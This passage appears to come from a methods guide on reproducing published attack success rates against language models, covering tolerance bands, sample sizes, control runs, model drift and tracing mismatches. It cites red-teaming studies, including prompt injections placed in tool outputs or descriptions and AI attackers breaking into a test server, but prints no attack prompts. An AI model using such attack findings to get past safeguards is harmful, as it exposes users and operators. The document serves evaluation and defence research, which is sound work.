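Even if the band stays fixed, a tester can easily push the measured rate into it by looking for bugs only after a disappointing result. Fang and colleagues, for example, reserved their repair step for large shortfalls and kept a repaired version only if its rate was no lower than the first version's.

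Suppose the published rate is 72% but the underlying rate in the new setup is 60%. The tester runs 50 requests. If the result is below 62%, the tester changes something in the code and runs them again, stopping at the first result of 62% or more. If no run reaches 62%, the tester keeps the best result. Suppose also that the code changes have no effect on the attack.

| Runs allowed | Chance of reporting 62% or more | Average reported rate |
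|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 69% | 63.5% |
| 5 | 95% | 65.8% |

If the tester can make up to five runs, an attack whose true success rate is 12 points below the published figure will nearly always score within 10 points of that figure at least once. The tester may then believe that the last change fixed the problem.

If the copy is faithful and the underlying rate is 72%, the first run falls more than 10 points short about 4.5% of the time. Repeating only those runs, once each, and reporting the new result cuts this to 0.2%, while about 3.8% of results still overshoot by more than 10 points. The average rises only to 72.6%, but someone who collected many such re-runs would find almost no large shortfalls and might conclude that published rates are, if anything, too low.

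Real repairs change the attack, which adds a second bias. Suppose a correct copy would succeed on 60% of requests, but a formatting error in the tester's code lowers the rate by 12 points and a lenient score parser raises it by 6, so the first run gives about 54%. The tester fixes the formatting and gets 66%. That looks close enough to the published 72%, so the tester stops looking for faults and never fixes the parser. Fixing both would have given 60%, 12 points below the published rate.

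An overshoot of 10 points deserves as thorough an inspection as a shortfall of 10 points, and so does a result inside the band. If an inspection leads to a repair, the run after the repair replaces the earlier one, even if its rate is further from the published rate.

Debugging is a normal part of the work. A tester who left a missing system prompt unfixed would be measuring the effect of the missing prompt. The tester debugs on perhaps 30 requests that are not in the test, then freezes the code and runs the test requests once. If the published set has only 50 requests, it is better to write or borrow similar ones for debugging than to use up part of the set.

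Debugging on separate requests prevents a tester from repeating the final run until it passes by luck, but the tester can still tune the attack until it reaches 72% on the debugging set. Each change should therefore correct a difference from the published procedure, such as a truncated response or a wrong template. A low rate is a reason to look for a fault, but it doesn't show that a particular change corrects one.

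Some faults will appear only after the freeze. After seeing results, Singh found that two defects had silently dropped some comparisons. Fixing the defects enlarged the collection by 44% and left the audit's main verdicts unchanged. Singh disclosed that the repair came after the results and published both versions, so readers can judge its effect.

### Choosing the width

The best basis for the tolerance band's width is the smallest difference that would change someone's decision. Suppose a paper reports a 72% success rate for its own attack and 60% for the best rival. A drop of 12 points would erase the attack's lead, so the band has to be narrower than ±12 points. A company that would add a safeguard if an attack's success rate rose by 5 points needs a band narrower than ±5 points.

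Readers may need tolerance bands of different widths. One vendor document in Singh's audit sets no limit, on the grounds that "users might have different tolerances on accuracy impact". A tester with two audiences can register two bands, as long as both are in the plan and both verdicts appear in the results.

The tester can run a pilot, repeating the whole procedure several times on the debugging requests, to see how much the result varies. Suppose five passes through 100 such requests give success rates of 70%, 74%, 71%, 76% and 69%. Their standard deviation is 2.9 points, so two single passes would typically differ by about 4 points (2.9 × √2) and sometimes by 8.

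This spread does not justify setting the band at ±8, because most of it is probably sampling noise, which the tester can reduce with more requests. If the 100 requests have the same mix of difficulty as the earlier invented set in which half always succeed, the randomness of the responses alone would give a standard deviation of about 3.1 points. The pilot therefore shows no sign of any other variation, although five passes are too few to rule it out.

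Variation that would remain even with more requests is a better reason for a wider band. An attack that searches for its prompts may find better ones in one run than in another. Singh measured a similar effect by compressing the same models five times with each of two methods, using a different random sample of calibration text each time. On a set of mathematics problems, one model's accuracy with the first method minus its accuracy with the second was +2.2, +1.6, −2.3, +0.2 and +1.2 points. Changing the sample reversed the ranking of the methods in five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, which a single run of each method would not have revealed.

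The re-creations by Fang and colleagues differed from the published rates by nearly 6 points on average, so a tester who rewrites the code should expect to miss a band of ±3 points fairly often, even with careful work. These gaps include sampling noise and reflect only one team's results. A tester can use them to reject a band as unrealistic, but must still check separately that a wider band is good enough for the decision.

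The tolerance band must be narrow enough for a match to inform the decision that depends on the result, but no narrower than the variation that remains even with many requests. If no width meets both conditions, the setup is too unstable to test for equivalence. The tester should then repeat the whole procedure several times and average the results, or give up the equivalence claim, because a match within a wider band would not help with the decision.

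### Rates near zero

A band of ±10 points makes no sense around a published rate of 2%, because it would include anything from 0% to 12%. A ratio band works better. With a factor of two in each direction, the tester accepts underlying rates from 1% to 4%.

The test is the same as before, but on the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates, which makes halving and doubling equally large. If the runs have x₁ and x₂ successes and rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the log ratio is approximately

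√((1 − p₁)/x₁ + (1 − p₂)/x₂).

The tester declares a match if the 90% interval for the log ratio lies between −0.693 and +0.693, the logarithms of one half and two.

At low rates, precision depends almost entirely on the number of successes. Each run needs about 35 successes to have an 80% chance of showing a match when the underlying rates are equal. That takes about 1,750 requests per run at a rate of 2%, and about 17,800 at 0.2%, the one-attempt rate for Claude Opus 5. No re-run can confirm a published figure within a factor of two if that figure is based on five or fewer successes, because the figure's own uncertainty is wider than the band. The approximation is rough for counts this small, but the practical conclusion holds. If the published run had no successes, the ratio is undefined, and the tester has to test an upper limit on the rate instead.

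### One-sided bands

A tester who only wants to know whether a copy of an attack is too weak doesn't mind if it succeeds more often than the original, so the band needs only a lower edge, for example 10 points below the published rate. The tester then runs only one of the two one-sided tests, which medical researchers call a non-inferiority test. It needs about 28% fewer requests than a two-sided band when the underlying rates are equal, but it can't support the claim that the rates match, because the new rate may be much higher.

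When a developer promises that an attack succeeds on no more than 5% of requests, the tolerance band needs only an upper limit. The required number of requests depends heavily on how far the true rate is below 5%. If the true rate is 2%, roughly 250 requests give an 80% chance of confirming the promise, but if it is 4%, the tester needs about 2,700 for the same chance.

The plan has to state the direction. A tester who waits for the result can choose whichever edge the rate did not cross.

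### Deriving the sample size

A test's *power* is its chance of showing a match when there is one. Testers commonly aim for 80%, and the calculation starts from the assumption that the two underlying rates are equal.

Let m be the width of the band on one side, d the measured difference and SE its standard error. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side of d, so the tester declares a match if

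|d| + 1.645 × SE < m.

If the underlying rates are equal, d varies around zero and can miss the band at either edge. For 80% power, the tester can accept a 10% chance of missing at each edge. A normal distribution has 10% of its area beyond 1.282 standard errors on one side, so the band has to satisfy

m = (1.645 + 1.282) × SE, or SE = m/2.93.

For a band of ±10 points, the standard error of the difference therefore has to be 3.4 points or less. With n₁ published requests, n₂ new ones and a common underlying rate p, the standard error for independent runs is √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)). Putting in p = 0.72 and solving gives

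1/n₁ + 1/n₂ = 1/172.6.

If the tester treats the published rate as exact, the 1/n₁ term disappears and the re-run needs 173 requests. Otherwise, the error in the published rate makes up part of the total error allowed, so the re-run needs more than 173.

| Published requests | 90% margin from the published run alone | New requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±10.4 points | No number is enough |
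| 100 | ±7.4 points | No number gives 80% power |
| 200 | ±5.2 points | About 1,260 |
| 500 | ±3.3 points | 264 |
| 1,000 | ±2.3 points | 209 |
| 5,000 | ±1.0 point | 179 |
| Fixed claim | None | 173 |

If the published run used 50 requests, its margin alone is wider than the band, so even an unlimited independent re-run could not establish a match. With 100, a re-run can establish a match, but its power never exceeds 44%. For any re-run to reach 80% power, the published run needs at least 173 requests, and just above that number the re-run has to be enormous. A tester planning both runs would need 346 requests in each to reach 80% power.

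The published sample is fixed, but the tester can check whether it is too small before spending any money. If it is, the tester can ask the authors for more data, set a wider band if that would still serve the decision, or report the difference with its interval without claiming a match. A tester with access to the original model can also build a larger baseline.

Halving the width of the band quadruples the required sample. For a fixed claim, a band of ±5 points takes about 690 requests, and a band of ±2 points takes about 4,300.

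The required sample size also rises if the underlying rates differ a little, as they usually will. Suppose the claim is a fixed 72% and the underlying rate in the re-run is 69%, well inside the band. With 173 requests, the chance of showing a match falls from 80% to about 62%. Getting back to 80% takes about 270 requests, or about 550 if the underlying rate is 67%. Planning for a true difference of two or three points is prudent, since the calculation for equal rates gives the smallest sample that could be enough.

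These figures assume independent requests with one outcome each, drawn from the same kind of pool in both runs. If the re-run draws several responses per request, the tester has to multiply the planned number of responses by the design effect. The formula also uses a normal approximation, so simulating the planned test a few thousand times is a useful check on its power.

### What pairing saves

If both runs use the same requests and the authors have released the outcome for each one, the tester can plan a paired comparison. Each request then contributes −1, 0 or +1 to the difference. If the underlying rates are equal, the variance of this contribution is simply the share of requests on which the two runs disagree, written p_d. The number of requests needed is

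n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × p_d/m².

In the invented set where half the requests always succeed, two faithful runs disagree on about 20% of requests. The tester then needs 170 requests for a band of ±10 points. If the published run had 200, the tester can run the same 200 once each, whereas an independent re-run would need about 1,260 new requests.

Pairing helps less with the published run of 50. Even if both runs had 36 successes, they would pass the test for a match within ±10 points only if they disagreed on eight requests or fewer, and about ten disagreements are normal for this set. Drawing many more responses to each request in the re-run raises the power to 45% at most, because it doesn't reduce the randomness in the 50 published responses.

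Singh gives the same formula in a toolkit for testing compressed models, but uses 0.842 where the derivation above uses 1.282. When the true difference is zero, that value gives a 20% chance of failure at each edge of the band, so the total chance of failure is 40% and the power is 60%, not the stated 80%. The toolkit's sample sizes need to be about 1.39 times as large for 80% power. For MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a band of ±2 points needs about 3,000 questions instead of the published 2,164. Using 0.842 is correct for a one-sided band, and nearly correct for a two-sided band when the true difference is large enough that only one edge matters.

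The correction does not affect Singh's estimate of the saving, because it applies equally to the paired and unpaired calculations. Across 11 benchmark families, pairing reduced the number of items needed by a factor of 2.3 to 14.7. In the invented attack set the factor is only about two, because random sampling makes even identical setups disagree fairly often, whereas a compressed model usually gets the same questions right as its original.

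The required sample size depends more on how often the two setups disagree than on how hard the test is. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, needs only about a third as many items as MMLU, because compressed models and their originals disagreed on about 5% of its questions and 14% of MMLU's. The tester should therefore measure disagreement by running the new setup twice on the debugging requests. If the two runs disagree on 10 of 50 requests, the estimate is 20%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 11% to 33%. Those bounds correspond to sample sizes of about 100 and 280, so a cautious tester plans nearer the upper end. The original and new setups may also disagree more often than two runs of the same setup.

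### The plan to register

The tester should publish the plan with a date that others can verify. Gringras used the Open Science Framework, a public site for registering studies, and Singh stored each frozen file in a code repository with a record of when it was saved.

The plan has to cover small choices about the analysis as well as the band. Gringras listed 29 decisions that could affect the results, including which models to include and how to treat answers that the software couldn't read. Suppose 338 of 500 responses succeed and the judge's verdict is unreadable for another 30. Counting those 30 as failures gives 67.6%, and leaving them out gives 71.9%. Either rule may be defensible, but the tester shouldn't choose between them after seeing which result is closer to the published 72%.

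Scoring code can make an even larger difference. Singh scored the same 1,000 answers to mathematics problems with two standard rules for extracting the final number, and measured an accuracy of 23.2% with one and 56.6% with the other. The stricter rule rejected, for example, answers that contained a dollar sign.

A tester who checks for a match after 200, 300 and 400 requests, and stops at the first match, has three chances to declare a false one, which can raise the error rate from 5% to as much as 15%. The simplest stopping rule that prevents this is to wait until the run is complete before computing the success rate. If stopping early would save a lot of money, the tester can plan three checks and divide the 5% between them, which makes each check stricter.

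A plan also needs a procedure for amendments. After discovering that the registered sycophancy questions did not test sycophancy, Gringras added a replacement in a dated addendum and kept the original questions as a control. With each amendment, Singh recorded whether anyone had already looked at the results, so that readers can judge how far to trust the changed analysis.

The following plan is for an invented re-run of a published 360 successes out of 500. It fits on one page.

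| Item | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Published figure | 72%, 360 of 500 requests, treated as an estimate with its own error |
| Estimand | The chance that one response to a request succeeds, averaged over the 500 published requests |
| Conditions | Same model version, attack templates, system prompt, temperature and token limit. Known mismatch: the original helper model is unavailable, and the plan names its replacement |
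| Judge | Same judge version, prompt, threshold and parsing code. A person who cannot see the verdicts labels 50 random successes and 50 random failures |
| Band | ±10 points, because the published attack led its nearest rival by 12 |
| Sample size | All 500 requests, one response each. By the unpaired formula, power is about 94% if the underlying rates are equal and 87% if they differ by 2 points |
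| Exclusions | Drop a request only if the provider returns no response after five tries. Refusals, empty responses and cut-off responses go to the judge. A person labels any response with an unreadable verdict. If more than 10 requests drop out, give no verdict |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 500 requests and compute no success rate before then. If the provider changes the model during the run, discard the run and start again |
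| Verdict rule | Newcombe's unpaired interval. Match if the 90% interval is wholly inside the band, mismatch if it is wholly outside, otherwise inconclusive. Also report whether the 95% interval includes zero |
| Repairs | Debug on 30 other requests, then freeze the code. Date any later change, state whether anyone had seen the rates, and report the results before and after it |

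## Running the control, testing the new model and tracing a mismatch

Suppose a paper reports that an attack succeeded on 144 of 200 requests (72%) against a model that its developer has since replaced. A tester with a registered plan wants to know how well the attack works against the replacement. As a control, the tester first runs the old model in the new setup on the same 200 requests and gets 116 successes (58%). The attack then succeeds on 82 requests (41%) against the new model.

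### What the control run separates

Without the control, the tester would have compared 41% with the published 72% and credited the new model with a 31-point improvement. With the control, the tester can separate the part of that gap that comes from differences between the re-run and the published test from the part that comes from the new model.

| Comparison | Difference (points) | 95% interval | What changed |
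|---|---|---|---|
| New model against published rate | −31 | −40 to −21 | Model and setup |
| New model against control | −17 | −26 to −7 | Model only |
| Control against published rate | −14 | −23 to −5 | Setup only |

Only 17 of the 31 points can be attributed to the new model. The other 14 are the gap between the published figure and the control result from the tester's setup, and this gap doesn't depend on the new model. The intervals come from Newcombe's method. The simpler Wald formula gives an interval of 7 to 27 points for the new model's share.

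An error in the control's measured rate raises one share and lowers the other. If the old model's underlying rate in the new setup is 62%, the model accounts for 21 points and the setup for 10. The control should therefore get as many requests as the new model. Splitting the 400 requests 100 to 300 instead of evenly would widen the margin on the model's share from about ±10 points to ±11.

The 17-point difference between the models doesn't depend on the published figure, so weak evidence for that figure doesn't make the difference less certain. If the 72% had come from 36 of 50 requests, the interval for the model's share would stay the same, but the interval for the setup's share would run from −27 to +1, and the tester could not tell whether the setup made any difference.

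Running the control first saves the tester from paying to test the new model in a broken setup. But days may pass between the runs, and a provider may change something in the meantime. Repeating some of the control requests while testing the new model would reveal a large change.

### Whether the setup affects both models alike

The 17-point gap was measured in the new setup. The tester can claim the same gap for the original setup only by assuming that the change in setup shifts both models' success rates by the same number of points. The new model would then score 41 + 14 = 55% in the original setup. If the change instead multiplies both rates by the same factor, the predicted score is 51%. If it multiplies both models' odds of success by the same factor, the prediction is 56%.

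These predictions are close to each other because 41% is in the middle of the scale. If the new model had scored 3%, the predictions would be 17%, 4% and 5%, and adding 14 points would make little sense.

The assumption can also fail completely. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) ran prompt injections from AgentDojo against 13 models. They put identical injected text in either a tool's output or its description, and kept the tasks and the success check the same. The attack success rate for Gemini 3 Flash rose from 8.8% with the text in the output to 74.6% with it in the description. For GPT-4.1 it fell from 54.9% to 6.8%. In 35 of the 78 pairs of models, the model with the higher attack success rate changed.

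Suppose a tester had used GPT-4.1 as the old model and Gemini 3 Flash as the new one, and had put the injection in the description, where the original study put it in the output. The control would have shown a large setup effect, with GPT-4.1's attack success rate falling from 54.9% to 6.8%. Gemini 3 Flash would have looked 68 points more vulnerable than GPT-4.1, although it was 46 points less vulnerable in the original setup. Moving an injection is a bigger change than most accidental mismatches, and these two models are extreme cases, but a control on one model can't guarantee how another will respond.

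A third model can provide a partial check if it was also tested in the original paper and is still available. Suppose its published rate is 64% (128 of 200). If it scores 50% in the new setup, it has fallen 14 points, as the control did. If it scores 66%, it has risen 2 points, a shift that differs from the control's by 16 points. The 95% interval for that difference is about 3 to 29 points, so the setup affects the two models differently.

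This check is imprecise because it combines the errors of four rates. With 200 requests per rate, the margin is about ±13 points, so two similar shifts rule out only a large discrepancy. A third model from the same family as the new one is the most informative choice, but it can't show how the new model would have behaved. Without such a check, the tester should report the 17 points as a difference in the new setup and make no prediction about the original.

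### When the old model has changed or gone

A control has to run on the old model, but a hosted model can change while its name stays the same. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, then withdrew it within four days. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that the model kept the same label throughout. A researcher who got a different result that week could not tell whether the earlier finding was wrong, the method differed or the model had changed.

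Ristea and Mavroudis also examined the system fingerprint, a code OpenAI returned with each response to identify the configuration that produced it. From March to May 2026, they sent the same prompt with the same settings and collected 11,600 fingerprints for each of six model names. A snapshot dated May 2024 varied least, with 37 different fingerprints, while the general name "gpt-4.1" had 223. No fingerprint accounted for more than 18.8% of the responses under any name.

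These figures show that the serving configuration varies, but not that the model's behaviour does. OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the code covers, and a move to different hardware might change the code without noticeably changing the answers. OpenAI has also marked the field as deprecated, so testers can't rely on it being available.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used a test closer to behaviour in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They sent each model the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities that the provider returned for the most likely first tokens of the reply. These probabilities vary from call to call, so the researchers compared their averages over successive days and flagged only large jumps. They monitored 189 endpoints (each a model as served by one provider) every hour for more than four months.

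The team found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.9 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of them affected open-weight models, whose developers publish the model files, and none affected the 19 endpoints that OpenAI hosted itself. Those 19 included the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, for which Ristea and Mavroudis later counted 129 fingerprints. The two studies cover different months, but together they suggest that a new fingerprint is weak evidence of a changed model. The 37 changes are unconfirmed. When the team asked about some of them, two providers did not reply and two others declined to give details.

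A tester can do the same check at the start and end of each run, since a year of hourly checks would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1 prices. The check works only where the provider returns token probabilities, which 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter did. It could also miss a new filter that acts only on harmful requests, because its prompt, the letter "x", would not trigger the filter. Resending a few dozen of the plain harmful requests would cover that gap.

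If the authors used a general name such as "gpt-4o" and the provider still offers a dated snapshot from the same period, that snapshot is the best control. Ristea and Mavroudis found that "gpt-4o" and the August 2024 snapshot shared 121 fingerprints, which is consistent with OpenAI's documentation that the general name pointed to that snapshot. Providers move such names to newer versions, so the tester should look up which version the name pointed to when the authors ran their test.

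If the provider has retired the model, the tester can use an open-weight model from the same paper instead. The tester downloads the original files and runs them locally, because most of the changes the monitoring study found were in hosted copies of open models. If the open model reproduces its own published rate, the setup is probably sound, though the tester still has to assume that it would have worked as well for the retired model.

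If the old model's responses were released, the tester can check the judge separately by rescoring them. Suppose there are 200 responses, and the tester's judge counts 130 successes where the original judge counted 144. The difference between judges then accounts for 7 percentage points of any gap, at least on the old model's responses. Rescoring can't reveal a fault in the tester's copy of the attack or the scaffold, because neither produced those responses.

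When none of these options is available, the tester can still publish the new model's 41% with its count and conditions. To compare it with the earlier result, the tester can say only that the published rate for the previous model was 72% and that the difference may come from the model, the setup or both.

### Varying outputs at temperature zero

Responses still vary between runs at temperature zero, a setting many testers choose in the hope of getting identical responses and making any difference between runs easy to trace. Providers process many users' requests together in batches and spread them over different machines, which slightly alters the arithmetic. If two possible next words are almost equally likely, a tiny numerical change can affect which one the model picks, and the rest of the response then diverges.

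In *The Great Pretender* (2026), Monteuuis, Chen and Petit sent 20 harmless prompts to two commercial models ten times each at temperature zero. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that distinct outputs made up about 24% of repeated runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B.

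Answers with different wording can get the same label. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests, without any attack, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request five times at temperature zero, and a language-model judge labelled each answer as refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

| Model | Requests whose label changed, temperature 0 | Temperature 1.0 |
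|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

For Qwen 2.5, the five texts were identical on only 17.6% of requests, but the label changed on only 9.2%. Larsen's averages imply that two runs at temperature zero would disagree on roughly 2% to 6% of requests. On 200 requests, about 5 to 11 labels would change even with the same setup. An ASR would show fewer changes because it counts only successes and failures. However, requests under attack may be closer to the boundary between refusal and compliance, which would make their labels less stable.

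Some of these changes come from the judge. Even when all five responses to a request were exactly the same, Larsen's judge gave them mixed labels for 9 of 154 Qwen 2.5 requests and 1 of 643 Llama requests. The judge ran at its default temperature, which probably contributed. A tester can check for this at no cost by searching the saved responses for identical texts with different labels.

Results vary most for borderline requests. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several kinds of hardware and found that numerical variation hardly affects those near 0 or 1 but considerably affects those between 0.2 and 0.8. In Larsen's tests on Llama across all temperatures, labels were unstable for 89% of the copyright requests and none of the self-harm requests. Test sets with different mixes of requests can therefore have very different amounts of noise.

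The temperature setting may also have had no effect. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models taking an economics exam, OpenAI's API returns an error if a user sets the temperature on certain reasoning models, but the same call succeeds through OpenRouter. DeepSeek's documentation says that setting the temperature on its reasoning model causes no error and has no effect. When a paper gives "temperature 0" for such a model, the tester should treat the true setting as unknown.

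### Tracing a mismatch, cheapest check first

If the control's rate is higher or lower than the published rate by more than noise can explain, the tester looks for the cause. Three of the five checks below use only data the tester already has or can request.

| Check | Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Counts and failed calls | Fewer labels than requests | Dropped cases have changed the denominator |
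| | Errors or empty responses bunched in time | Outage or rate limit |
| | The success rate jumps partway through the run | A change at the provider or in the tester's settings |
| Saved responses, original judge | The published rate returns | The tester's judge |
| Request by request | Similar numbers of changes in both directions | Sampling noise |
| | Losses concentrated in one category of harm | A different dataset version or a new content filter |
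| | Losses concentrated among long or cut-off responses | The token limit |
| One condition restored | The rate recovers, then drops again when the tester undoes the change | That condition |
| Official code | The published rate returns | A difference in the tester's copy |
| | The rate stays low | A changed model, an undocumented condition, or an error or luck in the published figure |

Failed calls can look like refusals because both leave the attacker without an answer. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs in which language models tried to break into a test server, and 42 runs hit errors from the provider. The team searched the affected model's logs for refusal phrases and found none. Once the service recovered, the next four runs finished without errors on the same prompt. This suggested that the provider's server had been overloaded,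 because refusals would have continued.

The same study shows why the tester should plot results in time order. In one series of 100 runs, a database attack worked 84% of the time in the first half and 54% in the second (p = 0.002), so the overall rate of 69% doesn't describe either half.

To check the judge, the tester repeats the earlier comparison of judges on the control's saved responses. If the paper's original responses are public, the tester can also score those to see whether their copy of the judge gives the published labels.

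To compare results request by request, the tester needs the paper's original labels. Where the changes fall matters more here than the net change, so the tester sorts the attacks that succeeded in the paper but failed in the re-run by category of harm, response length, position in the run and reason for stopping. If these failures have nothing in common, the attack may be weaker overall, for example because a different helper model writes its prompts.

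The conditions table usually gives the tester two or three settings that could explain the mismatch. The tester restores each to its original value in a separate run, with everything else as in the control. Restoring several at once is quicker, but if the rate recovers, the tester will not know which change was responsible. If no single change helps, the tester should restore all of them together, because restoring one setting may have no effect until another is restored too. For example, a longer turn limit makes no difference if a short token limit ends the conversations first.

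Running the published code comes last because it may depend on outdated software or services that no longer exist. If it gives the published rate, the tester compares the exact text that the two programs send to the model. If it gives the tester's lower rate, testing an open-weight model from the same paper can help narrow the cause, since that model's files on the tester's computer haven't changed. If the rate for that model matches the published one, a change in the hosted model becomes a more likely cause.

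Someone who tests enough possible causes of a mismatch will eventually find one that appears to matter by chance. If ten conditions make no difference and the tester checks each at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 40%. With 200 requests per run and an underlying success rate of 58%, the highest of the ten measured rates would be about 5 points too high on average. Dividing the 5% by the number of conditions tested keeps the overall probability of a false alarm to at most 5%. The tester should also list every condition tried, including those that had no effect, and confirm the apparent cause in a new run.

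### A complete report

The following invented report takes the 72%, 58% and 41% from plan to verdict.

Before sending any test requests, the team registered two questions. The first was whether the old model's rate matches the published 144 of 200, and the second was whether the new model's rate matches the old model's in the same setup. Both comparisons use a tolerance band of ±10 points, because the team would add a safeguard if the rate rose by that much. The verdict depends on Newcombe's unpaired 90% interval. With 200 requests per run, the chance of confirming a match with the published rate is only about 44%, even if the true rates are identical. The team accepted this because the comparison between the models mattered more.

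The requests, attack code, system prompt, temperature and model snapshot match the paper's. The paper does not give a token limit, so the team used 1,024. The judge is the paper's classifier, with the same threshold. A person who could not see the judge's verdicts labelled a random sample for each model and found that the judge's error rates were similar across models.

In the first runs, the attack succeeded 116 times on the old model and 82 times on the new one. All 400 requests have a label, and errors were rare and scattered.

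After these runs, the authors sent the team their responses and labels. The team ran its copy of the judge on those responses and got 143 successes, one fewer than published. To trace the mismatch, the team compared the two runs' labels and found 45 requests that had succeeded only in the authors' run and 17 only in the control. In the control, the responses to 24 of those 45 requests had hit the token limit, compared with 11 of the other 155. The authors' log showed that their run had a limit of 2,048 tokens.

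The team then ran the old model three more times, each time restoring one of the original conditions. The original message format gave 119 successes and the original helper temperature gave 113, neither clearly different from the control's 116. The original token limit gave 135. Compared with the control, 31 requests changed from failure to success and 12 from success to failure (p = 0.005, below the threshold of 0.017 for three tests). The team kept this longer limit and reran the new model, getting 93 successes.

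**Results.** The team chose the longer limit after seeing the first results, so the report gives both sets.

| Comparison | Rates | Difference (points) | 90% interval | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model against published, limit 1,024 | 58% and 72% | −14.0 | −21.6 to −6.2 | −23.0 to −4.7 | Inconclusive, but lower |
| New model against old, limit 1,024 | 41% and 58% | −17.0 | −24.9 to −8.8 | −26.3 to −7.2 | Inconclusive, but lower |
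| Old model against published, limit 2,048 | 67.5% and 72% | −4.5 | −12.0 to +3.0 | −13.4 to +4.5 | Inconclusive |
| New model against old, limit 2,048 | 46.5% and 67.5% | −21.0 | −28.7 to −12.9 | −30.1 to −11.3 | Mismatch |

With the authors' token limit, the attack's success rate is lower on the new model than on the old one by more than the 10 points set in the plan. The team tested no other models, so this result applies only to its own setup.

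The attack succeeded on 135 of 200 requests against the old model, or 67.5%, which is 4.5 points below the published 72%. The data are consistent with a rate from 12 points below the published one to 3 points above it. That range includes the published rate but also extends past the plan's 10-point limit, so the run neither confirms nor contradicts the published rate.

That last paragraph is a suitable way to word an inconclusive result. It gives the count, the range consistent with the data and the limit that the range crosses. The data don't show the mismatch implied by "the attack failed to reproduce" or the match implied by "the result reproduced within the margin of error". "Nearly matched" is no better, because it implicitly widens the band.

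The authors' labels allow a paired comparison. With the longer limit, 30 requests succeeded only in the authors' run and 21 only in the team's, which gives a paired 90% interval of −10.4 to +1.4 points. This interval extends past the band by less than half a point. The team reports it as an additional analysis and keeps the verdict, since the plan specified the unpaired interval and the paired one also crosses the band's edge. To settle the question, the team would register a new plan with the paired interval as the main test and draw several responses to each request.
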